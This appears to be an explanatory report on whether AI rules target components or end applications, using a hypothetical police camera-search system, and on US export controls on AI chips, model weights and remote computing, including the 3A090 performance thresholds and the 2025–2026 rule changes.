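# Where AI rules draw the line between end applications and enabling components

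## What are the parts of an AI system, and why does it matter which part a rule names?

An AI system is usually the work of several companies. One designs the chips, another rents out the computers that hold them, another trains a model, and another builds the product that a hospital, a bank or a police force uses. Legislators have to decide where in that chain to impose duties. A law can name a finished product with a particular task, such as software that ranks job candidates, or a part that thousands of products share, such as a chip or a general-purpose model. Legislators have made this choice differently in four bodies of law: export controls, rules on surveillance technology, the European Union's AI Act, and government purchasing rules.

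A *component* is a part that one company supplies for use in a larger system, such as a chip, a trained model, a software library or a camera. An *application system* is a finished AI system that someone offers or uses for a particular task. The *integrator* is the company that combines components into an application system.

### From chips to users

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, divides the AI supply chain into seven stages. The first is semiconductors, which a few companies dominate. Nvidia holds 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chip design, TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of advanced chips, and ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that the leading factories use to print them. Most AI developers rent computing time from a cloud company, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft or Google. These companies bill by usage, so they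 already measure how much computing each customer uses. Data comes from web scrapes, crowdworkers and specialist labelling firms such as Scale AI.

Training uses computing power and data to produce a model. For a language model, the basic exercise is to predict missing words, over billions or trillions of examples. The result is a set of numbers, the *model weights*, and whoever holds them can run the model. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in training. A *foundation model* is one that a developer has trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) contrasts foundation models, which have no single task set in advance, with older AI. For example, a developer would train a credit-scoring model specifically for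 that use, often together with the lender, and both knew from the start what it was for.

Fine-tuning can adapt a finished model to a particular use. A company trains the model further on a smaller body of specialist material, such as legal documents. Wang and colleagues point out that the company can do this without knowing how the developer built the model, and the developer need not know what the company wants it for. How much the developer learns depends on the arrangement. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the commercial version as joint production, in which the developer supplies the model and the computing power, the customer brings data and expertise, and the result runs as an online service. The developer can then at least see that somebody is adapting its model, whereas a developer that publishes its weights for download may not.

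An AI system also includes ordinary software around the model, such as the screen a user types into, filters that block some outputs, and a database from which the system fetches documents while it answers. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes several arrangements in which different companies supply the parts. A company may build on Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's GPT model, and so have no direct contact with OpenAI. Or it may choose a model from a cloud company's catalogue and have a contract only with the cloud company. An AI agent, meaning a system that acts with some autonomy through outside tools, may use a search engine during a task, and the search company may never learn that its service has become an input to an AI financial adviser.

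The integrator builds a product from these parts and decides what it is for. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives the examples of a medical device company that embeds a diagnostic model in a tool for clinicians, and a software firm that integrates a foundation model into a system for screening job applicants. The users at the end of the chain are, in these examples, the hospital and the employer.

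The AI supply "chain" is closer to a network with loops, in which many firms are suppliers in one relationship and customers in the next. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) mapped about 9,700 organisations in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, starting from 36 model developers and searching news articles, press releases and company blogs for dealings among AI organisations between November 2022 and October 2026. Their map is densest around the big developers, where the search began, and omits private deals, so it probably undercounts small integrators most. Some companies also appear at several points in the network. Google, for example, rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, trains models and offers applications. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore advise lawmakers to regulate the role a company plays in causing a harm, whatever else the company does.

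### A police camera-search system

Suppose a city police force buys a system for searching its camera footage. The integrator that sells the system wrote the software that connects its parts but made little else. A hardware firm supplies the servers, which contain specialised AI chips. A foundation model, licensed from its developer, processes an officer's typed request and searches for matching scenes. A face-matching module from a specialist company compares a face in the footage with a gallery of photographs. The cameras are the ordinary kind that shops use.

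An officer types a description, such as a woman in a green coat pushing a bicycle, and the system returns clips. The officer picks out a face, and the face-matching module returns a likely name with a score for how closely the pictures match. Following one person across a city takes the combination of parts, most of which look harmless on their own. The same servers could run a payroll, the model drafts letters for other customers, and the face-matching module also unlocks office doors.

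This system is invented, but American police already buy similar ones. According to NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*, many forces feed results from facial recognition, gunshot detectors and drones into one central hub. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor NPR interviewed, finds these integrated systems far more worrying than licence-plate readers alone, although the plate readers have drawn nearly all the protest. Language models have widened what such a hub can look for. Schneier on Security's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) quotes the Financial Times as reporting that older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, while newer ones accept almost any description. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police had run at least hundreds of searches for particular people, including a "person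 on skateboard", on cameras from Flock Safety, a company best known for plate readers.

A police force's use of a component may differ from what the component can do. Dallas police are buying cameras that come with facial recognition, but a representative said the force does not plan to use it, as Wood reported in *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition* (2026). In Tennessee, the cameras are made by Flock and lack facial recognition, which Flock has said it will not add to its devices. That policy did not prevent an integrator from offering it. In May 2026 the video-analysis company VIDIZMO emailed a deputy police chief in Johnson City to offer a platform that searches Flock data by face, according to Bot Mutiny's *VIDIZMO Pitches Facial Recognition on Flock Camera Data* (2026), which summarises reporting by 404 Media. VIDIZMO's chief executive said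 the company had not yet run facial recognition on Flock footage or built the export tool, so the product it offered did not yet exist.

### Component rules and application rules

Suppose a legislature worries about police tracking people by their faces. It could regulate the chips, the foundation model or the face-matching module, which would affect every system that contains the regulated part. Or it could regulate face searches by the police, whatever equipment they use.

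The appeal of a component rule is largely practical, since a regulator has few companies to watch. Curl and Rozenshtein add that chips are unusually easy to govern. A chip can perform only a limited number of operations, so a supplier can cut off a customer, which nobody can do with a file that copies freely. Regulators can count chips and measure their performance, and the largest training runs need data centres big enough to show up in satellite images. A component rule also works against people courts cannot reach, such as foreign adversaries or anonymous criminals, because it takes effect before they get the component. A further argument for rules on foundation models is that applications can inherit a security flaw from the model they use, and one repair by its developer may save hundreds of integrators from having to fix the flaw themselves.

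But a rule on a component affects all of its uses, harmless or not. Limits on advanced chips constrain medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons development. A licence requirement for every face-matching module would burden office door-entry systems as well as police systems. Wang and colleagues think the problem is worse for foundation models, whose uses have no common purpose. A rule aimed at the model can target only technical properties such as its size or training compute, and the result, in their words, is "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Limits based on these properties also become outdated quickly. Once developers can reach the same ability with less computing, a fixed limit misses dangerous models while still restricting harmless ones.

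Companies can also design around a technical definition. Wang and colleagues cite the precedent of the European law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which alter genes at random. These methods fall outside the law's definition and may carry equal or greater risks.

A rule that names an application can target the harm that application might cause. If regulators know that a system diagnoses patients, they can set a maximum error rate, and if they know that it ranks job candidates, they can test it for bias. Agencies with expertise in medicine, road safety and employment already exist. An application rule also leaves low-risk uses, such as opening an office door, unregulated.

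But the regulator has to find the applications, and there are far more of those than there are chip designers. Some may appear without any purchase. The Dallas force, for example, already has the cameras and could presumably begin face searches by changing its policy. Applications are even harder to detect if they run entirely on the user's own machines. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, has noted that the models behind this kind of video search may increasingly run locally, without sending data to the large AI companies.

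The user who is responsible for an application may also know too little about it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. Suppliers withhold information, most likely for commercial confidentiality; a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk; and some risks arise from the way components interact, so they appear only in use. For example, a face-matching module that works well on passport photographs might do badly on blurred stills from a street camera, even though neither the module's maker nor the camera's maker had noticed a problem.

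Application rules can also weaken suppliers' incentives to check their own products. An article in Fast Company Middle East draws an analogy to restaurants. If inspectors visit only restaurants, their suppliers may relax their own checks and count on the kitchen to catch bad produce. A model developer might do the same when the law holds only the application builder to a safety standard. A large customer could guard against this by writing quality requirements into its contract, but a small integrator that depends on one of a handful of developers has little power to negotiate them.

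Curl and Rozenshtein's rule of thumb for choosing between the two approaches is that the less one needs to know about the circumstances to recognise a harm, the further up the chain a rule can apply. Sexual abuse images of children are harmful in any setting, whereas a fabricated video may be deception or satire, depending on how people distribute and receive it. They concede that few harms can be recognised without context, since even a model's detailed knowledge of viruses could help someone make a weapon or a vaccine. The harm from police face search clearly depends on circumstances, because the same match might find a missing child or identify a demonstrator. Wang and colleagues would regulate uses by default and reserve technical limits for severe and plausible risks that use-based rules cannot practicably address, though they do not think this should excuse the big model developers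 from responsibility.

### Six tests and four purposes

Legislators usually define what a law covers with more specific tests than whether something is a "component" or an "application". Six of these tests recur.

| Test | What decides the matter | Everyday illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Technical threshold | A property that someone can measure | Engine size separates a moped from a motorcycle |
| Design purpose | What the maker developed the item to do | A locksmith's pick exists to open locks; a hairpin may open one too, but its maker had hair in mind |
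| Stated purpose | What the seller offers the item for | A herbal tea may need approval as a medicine once the seller promises that it cures insomnia |
| Expected use or user | What the supplier knows or suspects about the customer | A shop may sell wine to an adult, but should refuse one who is plainly buying it for a child |
| Share of the finished product | How much of the whole the part makes up | A cake with a spoonful of brandy in it does not count as an alcoholic drink |
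| Exemption for ordinary commercial goods | Whether the item is in common use and on general sale | An office that reviews every equipment purchase lets staff buy a kettle without asking |

The tests can give different results for the same object. An ordinary camera falls below almost any technical threshold, yet a rule about expected users could still cover it when the seller knows who is buying. The tests also require different evidence. A threshold needs only a measurement. Teichmann notes that developers know whether they have used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, the figure that triggers extra duties under the AI Act. Design purpose and expected use depend on what someone had in mind or had reason to suspect. A stated purpose is easy to establish, but it is the seller's own account.

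The right tests for a regime depend partly on its purpose. Export controls serve national security and foreign policy, above all by keeping militarily useful goods and knowledge from hostile states. For AI, the United States has relied mainly on limits on advanced chips, which it first announced in late 2022. An exporting government seldom knows what a foreign buyer will build, so it has good reason to control the component.

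Rules on surveillance technology protect the people being watched. Some restrict exports of monitoring equipment to governments that might use it for repression. Others apply at home, such as several American cities' bans on the use of facial recognition by their own agencies. The harm comes from how an authority uses the equipment, much of which also has innocent uses.

The AI Act mainly regulates products and services on the European market. Schnurr describes its aims as promoting trustworthy AI and supporting innovation while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Harm to health, safety or rights falls on particular people, such as patients or job applicants, in particular settings, which favours rules about applications. Teichmann writes that earlier drafts dealt only with end uses and that the final Act added duties for the developers of general-purpose models.

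Purchasing rules govern the state as a customer, and are meant to get agencies good value and keep unsuitable tools out of public services. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that they can also shape the market, because companies compete to meet the standards federal agencies set for their purchases. But agencies also buy word processors and phones, many of which now contain some AI, and an official who had to run a full AI review on each one would have little time left to review the camera-search system.

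## How do US export controls treat chips and the machines that contain them?

Under US export controls, a company may need a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover items with both civilian and military uses. The bureau regulates AI hardware at the component level, setting performance limits for a single chip and applying the same limits to servers and other machines that contain one.

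### Finding the entry

An exporter looks for its product on the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories. Each entry has a five-character code. In 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics, the A for physical goods and the 090 for the particular entry. Codes that begin with 4 are for computers. If the product matches an entry, the exporter checks whether that entry requires a licence for the destination and whether an exception applies. Goods that match no entry are classed as EAR99, and exporters can ship most of them without a licence. A *catch-all control* can require a licence even for an unlisted item, because of who will use it or for what.

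The AI chip entries date from October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced controls on advanced chips and on computers that contain them. A revision under the same title, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), gave the entries most of their present form and extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to other countries that raise security concerns or are under US arms embargoes.

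Entry 3A090 covers chips above certain performance limits. Entry 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain even one such chip. One company objected that this classified a civilian product by a part inside it, and asked the bureau to exempt machines with one controlled chip unless they were built to evade a licence. The bureau refused because exporters could then avoid the chip entry by installing the chip in something larger. It also rejected the company's description of the rule, arguing that a controlled chip changes the technical character of a computer, so the computer itself belongs in a controlled entry.

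Entry 4A090 applies only to general-purpose computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not class network security appliances or DNA sequencers as computers, and it told exporters to classify such machines without regard to the chip inside. The entry also does not cover routers and switches. A server can therefore fall under 4A090 because of its processor, while a DNA sequencer with the same processor does not.

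Some products that contain these chips already had their own entries. Many servers encrypt data, for example, and the list has separate entries for encryption products. In 2022 the bureau addressed the overlap with a general clause covering anything elsewhere on the list that met or exceeded the chip limits. Exporters complained that their compliance systems could not handle items that in effect had two classifications. In 2023 the bureau replaced the clause by adding a ".z" paragraph to each of nine existing entries. An encryption product in entry 5A002 that also reaches the chip limits is now classified as 5A002.z. The other eight include entries for certain electronics, high-performance computers and encryption software.

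Suppose the integrator of the police camera-search system wants to export it to a country on the licence list. Any server with even one AI chip that exceeds the limits falls under 4A090 or a .z paragraph. These entries do not cover the cameras or the face-matching module, however much they contribute to tracking people. An integrator that sold the same hardware as a sealed video-search appliance could argue that the hardware was no longer a general-purpose computer, but would still have to check the encryption entries.

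### Measuring a chip

The main measure is *total processing performance*, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

The official formula counts steps that multiply two numbers and add a third, then doubles the count because each step is two operations. Data sheets usually count operations the same way. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest result. The exporter must leave out any gain from sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the speed listed on many data sheets.

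Nvidia lists the server version of its H100 chip at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, which is 989.5 trillion without it. Multiplying the second figure by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The later H200 has the same processing speed, and so the same TPP, but more and faster memory. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, performs 148 trillion operations per second and has a TPP of 2,368.

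The second measure is *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. (Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts.) The H100 has 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19.4. The H20 has the same area and a density of about 2.9. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
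|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The H100 and H200 exceed the first limit by more than a factor of three. The H20 does not meet the criteria in any row. It misses the third row by 32 points of TPP, about 1 percent, and the fourth because its density is slightly too low.

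The bureau added density in 2023 to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a designer cut the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold. But each would have a quarter of the area, so the density would stay at 19.4 and paragraph .a would still apply. Ten equal chips would fall outside the entry, because each would have a TPP of 1,583 and the entry covers nothing below 1,600. The buyer would then have to link ten times as many chips, which would lose some speed and use more power.

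Purpose matters even here, because the 2023 rule exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,285, which is too high for the exemption. The bureau created a licence exception for such cards and for the data-centre chips in paragraph .b. An exporter to China could notify the government and ship if the government raised no objection within 25 days. Nvidia also released a slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

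### Chips designed to fit the limits

The 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it had a processing performance of at least 4,800, calculated in a similar way to TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then released the A800, which kept the A100's processing speed but cut the link to 400 gigabytes per second, and later made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. It could sell the A800 and H800 in China without a licence under the chip entry.

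Slower links matter in large training runs, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In 2023 the bureau dropped the interconnect test after learning that chips outside the entry offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The A800 and the H800 then fell under paragraph .a on processing performance alone. In one reply to commenters, the bureau said it was keeping the transfer-rate parameter, but neither paragraph .a nor paragraph .b contains one.

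| Chip | TPP | Link, GB per second | 3A090 in 2022 | 3A090 after the 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Not covered |

Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the revision. It has 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, but it reads its memory faster, at 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350. The controls in 3A090 did not limit memory speed. Training a model depends heavily on processing, but memory speed is often the bottleneck when a finished model answers users, so the H20 remained useful for running models.

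In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) lists this among new restrictions on "certain companies' AI chips". That description fits because the bureau imposed the requirement by notifying an individual exporter and did not change the text of 3A090. By August 2025 the government was granting licences for the H20, and officials expected 15 percent of the revenue in return.

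### Parts "specially designed" for a listed item

An H100 falls under 3A090 whatever its designers intended, because the chip limits make no exception for intent. Elsewhere on the list, the purpose for which an item was developed can determine whether it is controlled, because many entries cover a machine together with parts or software *specially designed* for it. One company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to delete that phrase from the new chip and computer entries and use technical measures instead. The bureau declined, saying it needed the phrase to define what the entries were meant to cover.

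The American definition works in two steps, which lawyers call catch and release. The catch step covers an item if its development gave it the properties responsible for the performance or function described in the control list entry. It also covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with a listed item, so without the release step it would cover every screw in a controlled machine.

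The release step then frees many of these parts, though never a complete machine. A part is free on any of six grounds:

- The government has already classified it as something that does not depend on special design.
- It is a simple item such as a screw, washer, spring or wire.
- It has the same function and performance, and an equivalent form and fit, as a part of an unlisted product already in production.
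- Its developer knew that it would serve both listed and unlisted products.
- Its developer made it for general use, with no particular product in mind.
- Its developer made it for unlisted products.

For several of these grounds, the lightest-controlled products on the list count as unlisted. The last three require records from the time of development.

For example, the entry for a listed machine might also cover specially designed parts. The catch step would then cover the machine's cooling fan. The release step frees the fan if an equivalent one already cools an ordinary office server. If engineers developed a new fan for both machines, their design records can free it too, but a fan they developed for the listed machine alone stays controlled. An inspector could not tell which case applies by measuring the fan.

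### Products made outside the United States

American export controls also apply to some goods made abroad. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product is subject to the regulations if controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent for a few destinations, including Iran and North Korea. For some items the threshold is zero. "Controlled" content means parts that would themselves need a licence for the same destination.

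If a German company builds a million-dollar medical scanner with $40,000 worth of controlled American parts, those parts make up 4 percent of the price and the rule does not apply. The rule does apply if the company builds a $300,000 server with $200,000 worth of such parts, which is 67 percent of the price. An American manufacturer's server falls under 4A090 if it contains even one controlled chip, whatever the chip's share of the price.

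Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, moved the assembly and testing of partly American-made equipment to South Korea after the US government restricted one of its customers. Its compliance staff treated the equipment as Korean because the work there had substantially transformed it. But that test determines a product's origin for imports and does not appear in the export regulations. According to Miller & Chevalier, the company agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the transactions.

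A test based on American parts would miss many AI chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The *foreign direct product rule* addresses this with a test based on how an item was made. It can cover a foreign item that is the direct product of specified American technology or software. It can also cover the output of a plant if the plant, or a major piece of its equipment, is itself such a product. The rule has several versions, each with its own conditions about the item, how it was made, and its destination or user. A version applies only if all its conditions are met.

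The advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule covers items that reach the chip limits. Leading chip factories depend on American design software and equipment, so the rule covers nearly all advanced chips. It applied to certain groups of countries in 2023 and now applies worldwide, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains. Another version, from 2020, can cover ordinary products. In June 2026 the bureau fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and automotive software that two subsidiaries produced in Germany. Major components of their plants were direct products of American technology or software, and Bosch knew that the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates would use the products.

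One company warned the bureau in 2023 that such rules drive foreign manufacturers to redesign their products to avoid American technology, and asked it to exempt the least sensitive goods. The bureau refused to narrow the rules but said it was watching for this effect. In November 2026 it also restricted the de minimis allowance. Morrison Foerster reports that companies can no longer use the allowance for covered chips that they know will go into data centres selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered firms.

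### The January 2026 policy for China

Until January 2026, applications to send China chips above the limits faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. These chips still fall under 3A090 and need a licence.

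The government seems to have set these limits to fit existing products, whereas Nvidia designed the A800 and the H20 to fit earlier limits. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which the bureau also gives as an example, is just below both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits.

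An applicant has to meet several conditions:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- The total processing performance shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product.
- The chips must not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, who may not have remote access to them either.
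- The buyer must describe its physical security and screen its own customers, and the applicant must list expected remote users from China, Russia and six other places... 

- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, before export.

Because the cap is half of American sales, China and Macau can receive at most a third of the combined supply to them and the United States. The cap also excludes chips that a company designs only for China, since they have no American sales.

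In December 2025, President Trump announced that the government would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra (2026). The day before the new policy took effect, the White House imposed a 25 percent tariff on imported chips in the same performance range, with exemptions for most domestic uses. Chips from Taiwan that are bound for China have to enter the United States for laboratory testing, so the tariff can apply to them.

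The relaxation covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China and Macau* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial for a chip that its parent could apply to receive in China.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the change by saying that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology industry. He later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But since November 19, 2026, the bureau has also required a licence to send covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient belongs to a qualifying American company.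 The same rule added a control on remote access to chips and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government had never enforced.

### Harmless uses, redesign and verification

Companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2023 that the rules affected tens of millions of products and parts, and that small firms would give up lawful trade out of caution. The bureau replied that purely civilian sales are hard to identify because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the military and civilian sectors share technology. That is a good reason not to rely on a buyer's stated use, but it doesn't help buyers who really are civilian. The bureau has made allowances for some harmless products, such as gaming cards and DNA sequencers, but to do so it has had to return to judging what a product is for.

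The A800, H800 and H20 support the complaint that limits invite redesign, but each redesign sacrificed some performance. Nvidia cut the A100's link speed by a third to make the A800, and the H100's processing performance by 85 percent to make the H20. The second cut was much larger, so the 2023 limits did constrain what China could buy without a licence, at least for training. Their weakness was that they did not cover memory speed. The government took about a year to respond to the A800 and longer to respond to the H20, and sales in the meantime were lawful.

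Officials can check whether a chip exceeds a limit by measuring it. The 2022 rule left "operations" undefined, so companies could calculate different results for the same chip until the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the formula. A laboratory can now test a finished chip against its declared performance. Testing cannot show where the chip will go afterwards, however, and buyers have obtained restricted chips through intermediaries.

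Checking is also harder for a contract factory, which may not know what a customer's design can do. Under a separate rule from January 2025, factories must presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centres, unless they show otherwise. In November 2026 the bureau narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based.

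## Do export controls reach AI models, software and remote access?

Customs officers can stop a chip at a port, but a trained model is a file that its developer can send abroad over the internet or keep at home while foreign customers use it remotely. American regulations contained a control on such files from January 2025 to November 2026, but the government never enforced it, and no entry on the control list now names model weights. Using an American model from abroad generally needs no licence, though a new rule restricts the chips that foreign data centres use to serve large Chinese customers.

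### Entry 4E091, the control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List in January 2025. The entry covered the unpublished weights of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations, ten times the threshold for extra duties under the EU AI Act.

Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple formula:

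training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

Meta trained Llama 3.1, one of the largest published models at the time, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has 405 billion weights, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. A model of the same size would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

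Llama would have been exempt at any size, because the entry excluded models with widely available weights. The entry also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their training exceeded 10^26 operations, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. Requiring a license for a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. But a foreign developer could therefore narrow the American control by publishing a more powerful open-weight model.

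A company that fine-tunes a published model and keeps the result private has a closed model, but someone else did most of the training. The rule did not control such models unless the company had done a substantial part of the training itself, roughly a quarter. If a hospital group used 10^23 operations to adapt an open model that had taken 10^26, its share would be about 0.1% of the total. A controlled closed model remained controlled after fine-tuning, because the original training still counted.

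4E091 required a licence to export the model weights it covered to any destination, but a licence exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries send them anywhere except arms-embargoed countries. The rule also set security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad.

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, noted in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the web version of the announcement described the rescission as "announced" and the PDF version as "initiated". The department told the GAO that it had only begun the process. The GAO concluded in May 2026 that the Diffusion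 Rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress.

The formal repeal came on November 19, 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster, the rule removed 4E091 and most of the Diffusion Rule. It is an interim final rule, so it already has legal force, although the bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Unpublished weights can still be subject to the export regulations as unlisted items, so a catch-all control may require a licence for them.

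### The 2020 control on geospatial software

Five years before 4E091, the Bureau of Industry and Security had tried a much narrower control on AI. In January 2020 it began to require a licence to send certain software for analysing geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs, to any country except Canada. The software had to be specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model long used for recognising images, to automate that analysis. It also had to meet all four of these criteria:

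1. It has a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore.
2. It reduces variation among the positive examples by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains the network on the positive and negative examples.
4. It uses the trained network to find the objects in new imagery, by matching their rotational pattern with that of the positive examples.

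A product that failed to meet any one of the criteria was outside the entry. For example, a program that used typed commands instead of a graphical interface was not covered, even if it was otherwise identical to one that was. The entry did not cover a finished detector that counted ships but could not learn to find anything else, because it did not train a network. It also did not cover a tool that trained a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models and many image models. The police camera-search system would have been outside the entry because footage from street cameras is not geospatial imagery.

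The bureau placed the software in a temporary series of the control list. An item in that series moves to EAR99, the category for unlisted goods, after one year unless the bureau reclassifies it or extends the control. The bureau extended the control on this software in January 2021 and again in January 2022. For any extension beyond three years, the head of the bureau must publish a finding that the extension serves national security or foreign policy.

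The narrow wording spared makers of ordinary image software, whereas 4E091 could not have spared developers of large models with harmless uses. But the narrow wording also tied the control to one way of building the tool. An analyst can now use a general-purpose model that nobody specially designed for the job to find vehicles in a satellite photograph.

### Catch-all controls and the training of models

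Both entries described an item, whereas catch-all controls depend on how an item will be used or who will use it. An American exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the regulations if the exporter knows that the item will help to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or certain missiles. A similar control covers military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries. "Knowledge" includes awareness that such a use or user is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a company's deliberate disregard of the facts.

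A separate control covers military uses and users in a few countries. For China, it applies only to named items. Its definition of a military user includes national police, so it could cover a sale of the camera-search system to a national police force in one of these countries, but would not cover a sale to a shopping centre. The European Union also has a catch-all control for surveillance items that may be used for internal repression.

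The Bureau of Industry and Security issued three guidance documents on the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. One was a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. It explained how existing catch-all controls could apply when someone trains a model for a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, and the supplier knows that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The supplier may then need a licence to ship chips to the data centre that will do the training. A data centre that already has the chips may also need a licence if it starts using them for such training. An American citizen or company may need permission to provide any support for the work, even if nothing crosses a border.

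It is hard to prove that a cloud company knew how a customer would use a model. The company can see how many chips the customer rents and for how long, but it usually cannot tell whether the finished model will draft letters or sort intercepted messages. A foundation model might do both, and the customer may not have decided on a use yet.

### Why remote access may not be an export

Under the American regulations, exporting mainly means sending an item out of the country. A company that rents out computing power keeps its chips, and the customer receives only the results. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. The bureau took a similar view that foreigners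 could remotely use software on an American server as long as they could not download it and did not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

If a foreign police force buys the camera-search system, the integrator might install the foundation model on the force's own servers, in which case the integrator has exported the model's weights. The model could instead stay in Virginia, with the system sending it each officer's typed request. The officers might not notice any difference, but only requests and answers would cross the border.

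The same reasoning lets a company train a model on chips that it is not allowed to buy. A Chinese developer could rent H100s in a foreign data centre, and the rental itself needed no licence. Under entry 4E091, sending the finished weights to the developer could have needed a licence if the model was large enough. Without that entry, controls on such training depend mostly on the chips.

The bureau began to address remote access through conditions on chip sales, such as the customer screening and lists of remote users in its January 2026 policy for H200-class chips. In May 2026 it reminded exporters that advanced chips bound for a Chinese-headquartered company need a licence wherever the company receives them. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the guidance also allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice,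 but did not define the term.

### The November 2026 rule on data centres

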